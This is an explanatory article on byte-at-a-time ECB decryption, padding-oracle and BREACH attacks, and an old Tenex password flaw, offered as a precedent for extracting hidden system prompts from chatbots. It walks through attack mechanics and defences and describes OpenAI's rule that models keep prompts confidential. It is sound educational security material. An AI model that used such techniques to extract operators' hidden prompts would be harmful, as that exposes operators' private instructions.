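# Byte-at-a-time ECB decryption as a precedent for system-prompt extraction

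## What are a block cipher, an encryption oracle and a system prompt?

Byte-at-a-time ECB decryption is an attack on a misused cipher. It targets a system that attaches hidden text to a user's input, encrypts the two together and returns the result. An attacker who chooses the input carefully and repeats the request often enough can read the hidden text one byte at a time without learning the key. System-prompt extraction, a newer practice, targets the instructions that a company gives a language model, such as the one behind a customer-service chatbot, before a user types anything.

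In both byte-at-a-time ECB decryption and system-prompt extraction, an outsider uses a system's own answers to get at text that its owner wants to keep hidden. Cryptographers know exactly why the older ECB attack works and what stops it, which raises the question of how much of that knowledge applies to system prompts. No published work seems to compare the two attacks, so the comparison has to draw on separate results from each field. It also requires some terms from both.

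### Block ciphers and ECB mode

A block cipher encrypts data in pieces of one fixed length, called blocks. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a block as 128 bits, or 16 bytes, and a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks with a key as its parameter. A permutation maps each of the 256¹⁶ possible blocks to a block, with no two mapped to the same one. The key, a string of 128, 192 or 256 bits, selects one permutation from the family. Someone who has the key can apply the permutation to turn readable text (the plaintext) into ciphertext, and reverse it to recover the plaintext.

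Cryptographers want the mapping selected by the key to look random to anyone without the key, so that two blocks that differ in a single letter produce outputs with no visible resemblance. But under one key, a given block always produces the same output, and because the mapping is one-to-one, no other block produces it. Anyone who can compare two ciphertext blocks made under the same key can therefore tell whether the plaintext blocks were equal, even without knowing what they contained.

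Messages are rarely 16 bytes long, so a block cipher needs a mode of operation, a rule for handling longer inputs through repeated calls to the cipher. Dworkin (2001), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques*, defined five of them for computer data that is sensitive but not classified. The plainest is electronic codebook mode, or ECB mode. It cuts the message into blocks M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and encrypts each one separately under the same key k:

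Cᵢ = Eₖ(Mᵢ)

For a given key, one could in principle print a codebook that lists the ciphertext block for every possible plaintext block, and encrypt a message by looking up each of its blocks. A block that occurs twice in the message would then produce the same ciphertext block both times.

*Some Encryption Attacks* (Cash, 2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, illustrates this weakness with a drawing of a penguin. The penguin is still recognisable after encryption in ECB mode, because identical patches of pixels become identical patches of ciphertext. Under another standard mode, the same drawing looks like static. Using larger blocks has limited benefit. CodeAhoy's *Stream ciphers*, a chapter of an introductory cryptography text, repeats the experiment with a simulated cipher at several block sizes, and the broad shapes remain visible at all but the most extreme.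 An AES block holds only about five pixels of an ordinary uncompressed colour image. AES encrypts each block as it should, but the way ECB mode combines the blocks leaks the pattern.

Unlike other modes, ECB mode doesn't mix in anything that varies from one block or message to the next, which is also why it is popular with programmers who want a quick solution. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, call it the easiest and most efficient mode to implement, and point to many entries in the US national database of software vulnerabilities that trace back to it. Their examples include the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle, the automation server Jenkins and the video-calling service Zoom. In one revision of its guidance on keys, NIST did not recommend ECB mode for general use, but it removed that statement from the next revision. Mouha and Dworkin say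 the mode may suit some specific purposes.

ECB mode needs whole blocks, but a message usually ends partway through one, so the sender pads it, commonly with a scheme called PKCS#7. If the last block is k bytes short, the sender adds k bytes, each with the value k. With 16-byte blocks, a 22-byte message needs ten more bytes to reach 32, so it gets ten bytes of value 10. After decryption, the recipient reads the last byte and removes that many bytes. A message that already fills its last block gets an entire extra block of padding, 16 bytes of value 16. As Cash notes, without this extra block the recipient could not tell padding from a message that happened to end in the same bytes.

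### Encryption oracles

Looking at an encrypted penguin is a passive attack: the observer takes whatever ciphertext comes along. The attack at issue here is active, and it needs what cryptographers call an oracle. The word has a formal meaning in computer science, but CodeAhoy gives a working definition that is enough here, a "black box" that performs some computation for whoever asks. An encryption oracle takes text A from the attacker, appends a secret text S, encrypts the whole and returns the ciphertext. In ECB mode:

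C = ECB(k, A ‖ S)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The attacker picks A and sees C, but doesn't know the key k or the secret S, and so has to query the oracle to get C. The attacker is trying to recover S, and recovering all of it still doesn't reveal k.

A common example is a web cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back on each later visit so that the site can recognise the visitor. Suppose that a site's cookie contains the name the visitor chose at registration and a secret code that only the site should be able to read. The site encrypts the two together and gives the visitor the ciphertext. If the visitor registers as Margaret and the code is 20 bytes long, the text comes to 39 bytes, padding brings it to 48, and ECB mode divides it as follows.

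| Block | Contents before encryption |
|---|---|
| 1 | "name=Margaret;co" |
| 2 | "de=" and the first 13 bytes of the secret |
| 3 | the last 7 bytes of the secret and 9 bytes of padding |

Block boundaries fall every 16 bytes, regardless of where fields begin and end. A visitor can shift the secret relative to these boundaries by registering under a longer name, and the byte-at-a-time attack depends on this ability.

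A website can serve as an oracle for its attackers without anyone at the site intending it. The site encrypts names to make cookies, and visitors hold the ciphertext because cookies are stored in their browsers. CodeAhoy adds that an attacker with only clumsy control over such software can keep trying, since each useful answer has to come back only once, and that systems which mix a secret with text from outsiders are very common. According to Mouha and Dworkin, the usual requirement for confidentiality assumes an adversary who knows parts of the plaintext, can even choose them, and sees the resulting ciphertext.

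### Tokens and system prompts

A language model processes text as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a token as an atomic unit such as a word or a piece of a word. Software converts every message into a sequence of tokens before the model receives it, and the model's reply is also a sequence of tokens.

The model produces that reply one token at a time. It uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The loop ends at a stopping signal or a maximum length. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different replies.

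The input holds more than the user's question. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the tokens of the system prompt as s₁ … sₙ, those of the user's text as q₁ … qₘ and those of the reply as r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability of a whole reply is then a product with one factor for each token:

P(r₁, r₂, … | s₁ … sₙ, q₁ … qₘ) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | s₁ … sₙ, q₁ … qₘ, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

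Every factor is conditioned on the full system prompt, so the prompt can affect any word of the answer, even if the answer seems unrelated to it.

The system prompt is the text that a company places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, uses "operator" for a business or individual who builds a product on the model and "user" for the person who talks to that product. They can be the same person, such as a developer testing their own app. OpenAI uses "system message" for text that it adds itself and "developer message" for text from the firm that built the application. System messages take precedence over developer messages, and both take precedence over the user's messages. Most writers call both kinds of message the system prompt.

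Operators use the system prompt for instructions, a persona for the model to adopt, and information it would otherwise lack. They can also widen or narrow what the model does by default, for instance by limiting it to questions about their own product. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt reads "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A customer might find this rule odd, but a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays.

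Real prompts can be long and specific. The prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 includes a passage on the company's products, in case users ask about them, and explains how Fable 5.1 relates to a sister model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared that prompt with the previous one and found new rules on lyrics and on drawing well-known characters, along with a request to avoid the word "genuinely". In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) put the constitution at just over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published prompt for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, so that prompt was at most about 3,500 tokens. A short prompt for a small business might be a few sentences.

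Chatbot users normally see their own messages and the replies, but not the system prompt. Often this is just how the product displays a conversation, but some operators have reasons to keep the prompt hidden. A competitor could copy a carefully written prompt, which Das and colleagues count as its developer's intellectual property. They also warn that prompts may contain information nobody meant to publish, such as internal guidelines, who has which permissions, or how safety rules are set up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* mentions a further risk, that a person who can read the safety rules may find it easier to get around them.

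OpenAI tells its models to treat the wording of system and developer messages as private by default, while letting them share facts such as their knowledge cutoff and the tools they can use. It compares the model to a customer-service agent who may use what they learned from a training manual but should not hand the manual over. The rule also covers paraphrases that would let someone reconstruct the text. This instruction does not guarantee compliance, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document that contains it.

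Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for each current model in the company's consumer apps. Some chats use that version when web search is off, and other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Willison noticed the gap when Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that do not appear in the published text.

### The same ingredients in a different order

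The cookie system and the chatbot each hold a fixed secret, combine it with text from an untrusted user, and return something that depends on both. Each will usually do this repeatedly for anyone who asks. The question is whether the method that recovers the secret from the cookie system, or the measures that protect it there, have counterparts for the chatbot.

In the cookie, the encrypted text is the user's text A followed by the secret S (A ‖ S), whereas the model receives the system prompt S followed by the user's text Q (S ‖ Q).

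## How does the attack recover a hidden suffix one byte at a time?

Because the visitor's name comes before the secret in the cookie, a name of the right length produces a block in which all bytes but one are known. Choosing the length this way is called alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all.

Many programmers first meet the attack in Cryptopals' *Byte-at-a-time ECB decryption (Simple)*, a programming exercise in breaking cryptography. The student writes an encryption oracle that appends an unknown text to its input and encrypts the result with a random key, then has to decrypt that text by calling the oracle. To find the block size, the student first submits A, then AA, then AAA and so on until the ciphertext gets longer. The increase in length is the block size. To check for ECB mode, the student can then submit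 enough identical letters to fill two blocks and see whether two identical ciphertext blocks come back.

### A worked example with four-byte blocks

Suppose blocks are 4 bytes long instead of 16, and the secret is KEY742. The attacker doesn't know the secret or its length, and uses the letter A as filler.

The attacker begins with the input AAA. The oracle appends the secret, pads the result and encrypts three blocks:

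AAAK | EY74 | 2···

The dots stand for padding. The attacker sees only ciphertext, but knows that the first block encrypts AAA and one unknown byte, and saves that block. The attacker then submits AAAA, AAAB, AAAC and so on. Each guess fills the first block, so the first ciphertext block of each reply is the encryption of that guess alone. For the input AAAK, that block is identical to the saved one. Under one key, two different blocks never have the same ciphertext, so the first byte of the secret must be K.

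The attacker then shortens the input to AA, which shifts the secret one place to the left and makes the first block AAKE. Since the attacker now knows the K, this block again has only one unknown byte, and trying AAKA, AAKB, AAKC and so on reveals the E. The input A isolates Y, and an empty input isolates 7.

The attacker now has no filler left to remove and has recovered only one block of the secret. To continue, the attacker returns to the input AAA and looks at the second block of the reply, which encrypts EY74. The attacker already knows E, Y and 7, so only the fifth byte of the secret is unknown. The attacker enters the four-byte guesses EY7A, EY7B and so on, and compares the first block of each new reply with the second block of the saved reply. This comparison is valid because a block's position in the message doesn't affect its ciphertext in ECB mode.

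| Input | Text before encryption | Form of the guesses | Byte recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | AAAK EY74 2··· | AAA? | K |
| AA | AAKE Y742 ···· | AAK? | E |
| A | AKEY 742· | AKE? | Y |
| (empty) | KEY7 42·· | KEY? | 7 |
| AAA | AAAK EY74 2··· | EY7? | 4 |
| AA | AAKE Y742 ···· | Y74? | 2 |

The attacker can use the padding to find where the secret ends. PKCS#7 adds an extra block when the text exactly fills its blocks. In the example, the ciphertext is 8 bytes long for an empty input and for A, but 12 bytes long for AA. The two bytes of input and the secret must therefore total 8 bytes, so the secret is 6 bytes long.

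### The general rule

Number the bytes of the secret from 0, and let b be the block size. To isolate byte i, the attacker submits an input of length

L = (b − 1 − i) mod b

Here "mod b" means the remainder after division by b, taken between 0 and b − 1. Byte i of the secret then sits at position L + i of the whole text, also counted from 0, and

L + i = b⌊i/b⌋ + b − 1

where ⌊i/b⌋ is i divided by b and rounded down. This is always the last place in a block. The fifth byte of KEY742 has i = 4, so L = (4 − 1 − 4) mod 4 = 3. That gives the input AAA and position 7, the end of the second block.

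The b − 1 bytes in front of the target are either filler or secret bytes the attacker has already recovered, so the attacker has to work from left to right.

Fixed text around the input changes how much filler the attacker needs. In the cookie, "name=" comes before the visitor's name and ";code=" comes after it. Together they take up 11 bytes, so a four-letter name such as Anna brings the total to 15, and the first byte of the secret code completes the 16-byte block. To test whether that byte is x, the attacker registers as "Anna;code=x", which makes the first block "name=Anna;code=x". A site that rejected semicolons and equals signs in names would hinder this test, because the attacker has to submit the guesses as well as the filler.

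### What it costs

Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so a 16-byte block takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096. Guessing the whole block at once could take up to 256¹⁶ guesses, which CodeAhoy describes as a 39-digit number. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. The attacker also needs the saved replies, but only 16 input lengths are useful, from 0 to 15 bytes, so 16 extra requests are enough for a secret of any length.

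On average, the attacker finds each byte about halfway through the list. Duong and Rizzo (2011) used the same idea against encrypted web traffic in *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas* and put the average at 128 guesses per byte, or fewer if the bytes come from a smaller range. The 20-byte code in the cookie would take about 2,560 guesses on average and 5,120 at worst.

The attack saves guesses because the possibilities for each byte are added instead of multiplied. When an attacker guesses a whole block, a guess with fifteen of the sixteen bytes correct looks as wrong as one with none, since a good cipher produces an unrelated output for any change in the input. Alignment lets the attacker test each byte separately.

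### Why a stronger cipher does not help

The oracle does all the encryption, and the attacker only checks whether two of its outputs are the same. With a different key, every ciphertext block would have looked different, but the same guesses would have produced matches, so the matches contain no information about the key. The attacker ends up with thousands of known plaintext blocks and their ciphertexts, but AES is designed to protect the key even from someone who has these.

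*Laboratorul 06*, a university lab exercise on the attack from ocw.cs.pub.ro, observes that anyone who can fill a complete block has in effect an encryption oracle for any block they like. Without the key, however, they can't decrypt blocks directly. If the site has encrypted another file under the same key, the attacker can check a guess at one of its blocks, but can't shift that file against the block boundaries, and so has to guess all 16 bytes of a block at once.

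A longer key makes no difference because the attack doesn't search for the key. Larger blocks don't help either, because each byte still has only 256 possible values. A 20-byte secret therefore takes at most 5,120 guesses, whether the blocks are 16 or 128 bytes long. The attack only requires the cipher to map blocks one-to-one, which every block cipher does under a fixed key.

### When the system adds an unknown prefix

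Real systems often put something before the user's text as well. A follow-up Cryptopals exercise prepends a random number of random bytes, chosen once and reused, so the oracle encrypts prefix ‖ input ‖ secret. The attacker then doesn't know where the input begins relative to the block boundaries.

The university lab solves this with one additional step. The attacker lengthens the input one byte at a time and watches the ciphertext blocks. Each new byte changes the block where the prefix ends, as long as that block also contains some of the secret. Once the input fills the rest of the block, further bytes do not change it. With 4-byte blocks and a 2-byte prefix RR, the first block changes when the input grows to X and again at XX, then stays the same because its plaintext remains RRXX. The attacker concludes that two bytes of input complete the block, includes those two bytes in every later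 request, and ignores everything before the next block boundary. The attack then proceeds as before.

The unknown prefix adds only a few requests to an attack that takes thousands. A prefix whose length changed with each request would be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker could no longer use one reply to predict where the boundary would fall in the next.

### How often it works in practice

Cryptopals tells its students that, in its experience, the attack will get them code execution in security tests "about once a year". Code execution, the ability to run one's own programs on the target's machine, is about the worst result a security test can have. The remark is informal and isn't backed by a count of tests, but it comes from the cryptography practice of NCC Group, a firm that carries out such tests professionally.

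Programmers were still writing new software with ECB mode in 2025. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, examined 9,403 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. They found cryptographic code in 720 servers and mistakes in about 140 of those (19.7%). Their case studies include tools that offer encryption with DES, a much older cipher than AES, in ECB mode. The 19.7% covers every kind of mistake, including keys written into the program and outdated hash functions, so the share with ECB mode must be lower. A server that uses ECB mode is open to the byte-at-a-time attack only if it also attaches a secret to text from outsiders and lets them see the encrypted result.

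### An older case without a cipher

The same method once worked on a system that used no encryption. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a flaw in Tenex, a multi-user operating system. A Tenex program could gain access to another user's directory by passing the directory's password to a system call named CONNECT. If the password was wrong, CONNECT waited three seconds before reporting the failure, to prevent rapid guessing.

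CONNECT compared the supplied password with the real one character by character and stopped at the first difference. It received only the memory address where the program had put the supplied password, not a copy of it. Tenex divided memory into pages and notified the user's program when anything accessed a page that was not in use, even when a system call such as CONNECT did so.

Each of these features is harmless alone, but together they let an attacker recover the password. The attacker placed the guess in memory so that its first character was the last character of a page, and made sure the next page was not in use. If the first character was wrong, CONNECT stopped and reported a bad password. If it was right, CONNECT went on to the second character, tried to read the unused page and triggered the other report. Once the attacker had the first character, they moved the guess back one place,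 so that two characters fit on the page, and tried every value for the second.

Tenex used 7-bit characters, which have 128 possible values. According to Lampson, the trick finds a password of n characters in 64n tries on average, compared with 128ⁿ/2 for guessing the whole password at once. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. With a three-second wait after every wrong guess, the attacker would need about 25 minutes instead of more than three billion years. The delay, a reasonable defence against guessing entire passwords, did little to stop someone who could test one character at a time.

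The page boundary on Tenex played the same role as the block boundary in ECB mode. Against the cookie, the attacker shifts the secret. On Tenex, the attacker shifted the guess instead, which controlled how much of it CONNECT could examine before reaching the unused page. Nobody had considered that CONNECT could respond to a password with a memory error. Lampson calls the flaw an "obscure and amusing bug" and thinks the designers missed it because the system call's interface was more complicated than it looked.

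### Five conditions

The attacks on the cookie and on Tenex depend on the same five conditions. The secret stays fixed, the attacker can repeat queries, and an equality test shows exactly whether each guess is right. The attacker can also shift a boundary so that the test covers only one unknown unit, and that unit has few possible values. If any one of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or takes far more work.

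**The secret has to stay the same across requests.** If the oracle generated a new secret each time, the attacker could still work out K from the reply to AAA, but couldn't use the reply to AA to find the E that followed that K, because the second reply would contain a different secret. In the first reply, E is in the block EY74 with three other unknown bytes, so the attacker would have to guess all four together from 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. The key has to stay the same too, because a saved ciphertext block can match a guess only if the system encrypted both under the same key. Bard's *A Challenging but Feasible Blockwise-Adaptive Chosen-Plaintext Attack on SSL* lists a common key as the first requirement of a related attack on web traffic. For that attack, the victim's data and the attacker's guesses had to travel over the same connection in the same direction to share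 a key.

The attack needs repeated queries because a single reply gives the attacker the right block but nothing to compare it with. The number of queries needed depends on how many possibilities the attacker must test. In a scenario Bard published in 2006, the victim plays a small online game that secretly sends the guesses. Bard estimated 1.5 seconds per guess, or 600 guesses in a 15-minute session, and assumed pessimistically that only a third would get through. Those 200 guesses would be enough to identify which of 200 companies' shares the victim had bought, but they would find a four-digit PIN only 2% of the time, provided the PIN lay within a single block.

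The attacker must be able to test whether two ciphertext blocks are exactly equal. Randomised encryption can prevent this by making the ciphertext of a given block different every time, and so can keeping the ciphertext out of sight. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on trusted execution environments, which are processor features that keep a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both attacks use a device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. The processors encrypt memory with AES and mix in the physical address, so unlike in ECB mode, equal data at two different addresses gives different ciphertexts. But equal data written twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext, and both attacks exploit this. An earlier product, Client-SGX, resisted attacks of this kind by mixing in a value that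 changed with every write. Its maker has since discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance.

The chipmaker AMD instead restricts access to the ciphertext. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic, and that the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines on a server, used to be able to watch the ciphertext change. On current chips, AMD can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Equal data still encrypts to equal ciphertext, but software outside the virtual machine can no longer compare ciphertexts. Someone with a device on the memory modules can still read the ciphertext after it leaves the processor.

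**A boundary the attacker can shift.** The history of web encryption contains a near-perfect demonstration of this condition, because Bard had an equality test without control of the boundary, and Duong and Rizzo later added that control. Both worked on SSL and its successor TLS 1.0, the protocols that protected web pages at the time. These used a mode called cipher block chaining (CBC), which combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

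Cⱼ = Eₖ(Pⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁)

The sign ⊕ stands for a bit-by-bit combination in which using the same value twice cancels it out. The first block of a message has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value, the initialization vector or IV. SSL and TLS 1.0 took the last ciphertext block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper had already seen. To test whether an earlier plaintext block Pⱼ was equal to a guess G, the attacker got the victim's computer to encrypt the block IV ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁ ⊕ G at the start of the next message. The IV cancelled out:

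Eₖ(IV ⊕ IV ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁ ⊕ G) = Eₖ(Cⱼ₋₁ ⊕ G)

The result equaled Cⱼ exactly when G equaled Pⱼ. ECB mode allows the same equality test with no extra work.

Bard's attack could test guesses only against whole blocks, which limited it to data with between 2 and 1,000 likely values, surrounded by text the attacker already knew. Bard noticed that a four-digit PIN inside one block takes 5,000 guesses on average, but only 100 if a block boundary happens to split it into two pairs of digits, because each pair takes 50. With the 8-byte blocks then in use, Bard put the chance of an even split at 12.5%.

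Duong and Rizzo removed the need for luck with what they called a "chosen-boundary" attack. A malicious page makes the victim's browser request addresses on another site, and the attacker chooses how long those addresses are. The address comes before the cookie in the encrypted request, so each additional letter moves the cookie along by one byte. This let them recover login cookies, which are far too long and random for Bard's method. Their exploits worked on the major browsers of 2011.

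An attacker whose text comes after the secret has no such control. If an ECB oracle with 4-byte blocks encrypted KEY742 followed by the input, the first block would be KEY7 whatever the attacker typed, and finding it would take up to 4.3 billion guesses. The second block would start with 42 and end with two bytes of the attacker's choice, leaving 65,536 possibilities for the two secret bytes. With 16-byte blocks and a 20-byte secret, the attacker could not feasibly guess the first 16 bytes.

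The attack is faster when each unit of the secret has fewer possible values. If a secret has n units with v possible values each, the attacker needs at most v × n guesses if each unit can be tested separately, and up to vⁿ otherwise. If the cookie's code used only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, each byte would have 16 possible values instead of 256, and the worst case for 20 bytes would fall from 5,120 guesses to 320. If the attacker could isolate nothing smaller than a 16-byte block of random data, v would be 256¹⁶ and alignment would be useless.

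| Secret | Unit tested | Average guesses, unit by unit | Average guesses, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-byte block in ECB mode | 1 byte, 256 values | 2,048 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-character Tenex password | 1 character, 128 values | 512 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4-digit PIN split evenly by a boundary | 2 digits, 100 values | 100 | 5,000 |

Testing for equality is an inefficient way to find a byte. Each test checks only one value, so it takes 128 guesses on average. A yes-or-no answer can supply one bit of information and a byte has eight bits, so eight well-chosen questions would be enough, starting with whether the value is above 127. Other attacks come closer to this limit. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) describes one on RSA, a different kind of encryption, that can need as little as one query per bit recovered when the attacker already knows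 something about the end of the message.

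## Which defences ended such attacks, and which only slowed them?

The byte-at-a-time attack needs so few requests that a defender gains little by making each one somewhat harder. A lasting defence has to remove a condition the attack depends on. Cryptographers removed the equality test by replacing ECB with modes in which equal plaintexts don't produce equal ciphertexts.

### The chosen-plaintext game

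The usual standard for such modes is chosen-plaintext security, which cryptographers define through a game between an attacker and a challenger. *Protecting encrypted cookies from compression side-channel attacks* (Alawatugoda, Stebila and Boyd, 2014) gives the standard form. The challenger generates a random key and a random bit b. The attacker can ask the challenger to encrypt any messages, and then submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger returns the encryption of m₀ if b is 0 and of m₁ if b is 1. The attacker can request more encryptions before guessing b.

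Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time, so cryptographers measure success by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|

An attacker's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for never being wrong. A scheme has chosen-plaintext security if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

An attacker can win this game against ECB mode with one query. With 4-byte blocks, the attacker submits AAAA AAAA as m₀ and AAAA BBBB as m₁. Then b is 0 if the two ciphertext blocks are equal and 1 if they differ. This works with any block cipher, so the attacker's advantage is 1.

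A mode that hides repeated blocks within a message is still vulnerable to a chosen-plaintext attack if it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker can ask for the encryption of m₀ beforehand and compare it with the challenger's reply. Any scheme with chosen-plaintext security must therefore mix in something that changes from one message to the next.

Alawatugoda and colleagues use a second game to connect telling two known messages apart with reading an unknown cookie. The attacker chooses two possible cookies of equal length, and the challenger secretly picks one. The attacker can then submit any text to go before and after the cookie, as often as they like, and sees the encryption of each result. Alawatugoda and colleagues prove that a scheme with chosen-plaintext security also withstands this attacker. An attacker with a working byte-at-a-time attack could win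 the game by reading the cookie, so no such attack can exist against a scheme with chosen-plaintext security.

### A fresh value for every message

CBC mode can meet this standard if each message gets a fresh, unpredictable IV to combine with its first plaintext block.

Suppose the oracle that hides KEY742 switches to this mode. The attacker submits AAA as before, and the first block of the reply is Eₖ(AAAK ⊕ IV₁). When the attacker submits the correct guess, AAAK, the oracle uses a new IV and returns Eₖ(AAAK ⊕ IV₂). Unless the two IVs match, the blocks differ, just as they would for a wrong guess. With random IVs and 16-byte blocks, the chance of a match is 1 in 256¹⁶. The attacker can still shift the secret so that only one byte of the block is unknown, but can no longer test guesses for that byte.

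The IV doesn't have to be secret, and systems normally send it with the ciphertext. But an attacker who can predict it before choosing a plaintext can cancel it out and regain the equality test, as in Bard's attack on SSL. CodeAhoy gives the example of a database that encrypts everyone's records under the same key. A user who has a copy of the encrypted database and can predict the IV for their own next entry can use that entry to test a guess about someone else's, such as whether that person has a criminal record. An IV that is always zero, or fixed for each user, would allow this.

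Bard and another researcher, Moeller, independently noticed the flaw in SSL in late 2002, after others had found it in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The attack on SSH succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. SSH encrypts some header data ahead of the user's text, so the attacker did not control the whole first block.

TLS 1.1 fixed the vulnerability in 2006, but Duong and Rizzo could still exploit it in the major browsers five years later because many connections still used the older version. NIST (2026) announced in November that its next TLS guidelines will not generally allow TLS 1.0 or 1.1.

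Even with random IVs, a trace of the equality test remains, because an observer who sees two equal ciphertext blocks can compute the XOR of their plaintext blocks. Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* puts the chance of at least one match at 39% after 32 gigabytes of data with 8-byte blocks. With AES's 16-byte blocks, reaching the same probability takes nearly 300 billion gigabytes. The attacker also can't choose which blocks will match, so this doesn't help recover a particular cookie.

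### NIST's position on ECB mode

NIST approved ECB mode in 2001 but later decided to limit that approval to uses that other NIST standards specifically allow (NIST, 2023). An example is a challenge-response protocol, in which a device proves that it holds a key by encrypting a value it has just received. In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) drafted a stricter rule that would stop US federal agencies from using ECB mode to encrypt secret data, but would still let them decrypt data already encrypted with it.

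The draft tells applications to treat such old data as no better protected than unencrypted data. Refusing to decrypt a weak ciphertext doesn't make it safe if an attacker has already copied it, so Barker and Roginsky advise telling users about the loss of confidentiality and revoking or replacing the exposed secrets. According to the draft's status page, NIST stopped taking comments in December 2024 and had not published a final version by April 2026.

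NIST wants to retire ECB mode, but the same draft keeps AES acceptable with all three key lengths. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found by an AI model, that works only on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher and affects no system in use.

### Why encryption also needs authentication

Chosen-plaintext security covers an attacker who can have texts of their choice encrypted, but not one who sends altered ciphertexts to the recipient and watches the reaction. In 2002, Vaudenay showed that the second kind of attacker could decrypt CBC-encrypted messages, even with perfect IVs, if the recipient revealed whether a message had valid padding.

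To decrypt a block y in CBC mode, the recipient applies the cipher in reverse and combines the result with the preceding ciphertext block r:

P = Dₖ(y) ⊕ r

The attacker takes a ciphertext block y from a recorded message and puts a block r of their choosing in front of it. Changing the last byte of r changes the last byte of the decrypted block P, so the attacker tries values until the recipient accepts the padding. P then most likely ends in a byte of value 1, the padding for a message that is one byte short. Because the attacker knows r, they can calculate the last byte of Dₖ(y). XORing this with the last byte of the block that preceded y in the original message gives the last byte of the original plaintext block. The attacker then aims for two padding bytes of value 2 to find the byte before it, and so on through the block.

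This takes 128 tries per byte on average, or 1,024 for each 8-byte block, the usual size at the time. As in the ECB attack, the attacker guesses one byte at a time, so the possibilities for each byte add up instead of multiplying. Unlike in the ECB attack, the information comes from the recipient's error messages, and the secret can be anywhere in the message.

Vaudenay described several repairs that fail, such as encrypting twice in CBC mode. Another mode, HCBC, was proven secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, yet Vaudenay found that padding errors would reveal part of the key in one version of it. The proof was correct but assumed that the attacker never learned whether the padding was valid.

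Authenticating the message stops the attack. The sender adds a tag that only someone with the key can compute, and the recipient rejects any message with a wrong tag before checking anything else, so altered ciphertexts all fail in the same way. TLS 1.0 had such a tag but was still open to attack, because the sender computed it before adding the padding and the recipient therefore had to check the padding first. The attack on TLS was limited because a padding error ended the session, so an attacker trying to decrypt one byte had a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding before having to start again. WTLS, a version for early mobile phones, sent a warning and continued the session, which allowed the full attack.

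Newer modes combine encryption and authentication so that programmers don't have to choose which to do first. NIST plans to require these modes in its next TLS guidelines.

### BREACH: sound encryption and revealing lengths

An observer can usually see how long an encrypted message is. *BREACH* (Gluck, Harris and Prado, 2013) showed that the length alone could reveal a secret on a web page, one character at a time.

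Web servers often compress pages before encrypting them. The usual method, DEFLATE, replaces later copies of a repeated string with short references to an earlier copy. If a page contains a secret and text the attacker chose, it shrinks a little more when the two share a longer string.

The main target was Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's email service for browsers. Its pages contained a secret token of 32 hexadecimal characters, which the service used to check that a request came from the user's own page. The token appeared after the text "canary=" in the log-out link, and some pages also repeated the requested address. An attacker could therefore put "canary=" and a guessed character into the address. A correct guess made the repeated string one character longer, which usually made the compressed page a byte shorter. The attacker then kept that character and guessed the next one.

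The attacker had to watch the victim's encrypted traffic, for instance on a shared network, and get the victim's browser to send the requests, such as by luring them to a malicious page. Gluck and colleagues recovered the whole token about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds.

The attack works with any cipher, even one with full chosen-plaintext security. In the game that defines this security, the attacker must submit two messages of equal length, because encryption isn't meant to hide length. But messages of equal length can compress to different lengths. If the challenger compresses before encrypting, the attacker can submit one repetitive message and one without repetition, and tell them apart by ciphertext length. The combined system therefore lacks chosen-plaintext security even when the encryption alone has it.

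Alawatugoda and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Kelley and Tamassia to adapt the security game to compression, which only allows pairs of messages that compress to the same length. Any sound cipher passes this version with any compression method, so passing it doesn't show that a scheme resists BREACH, which exploits differences in compressed length.

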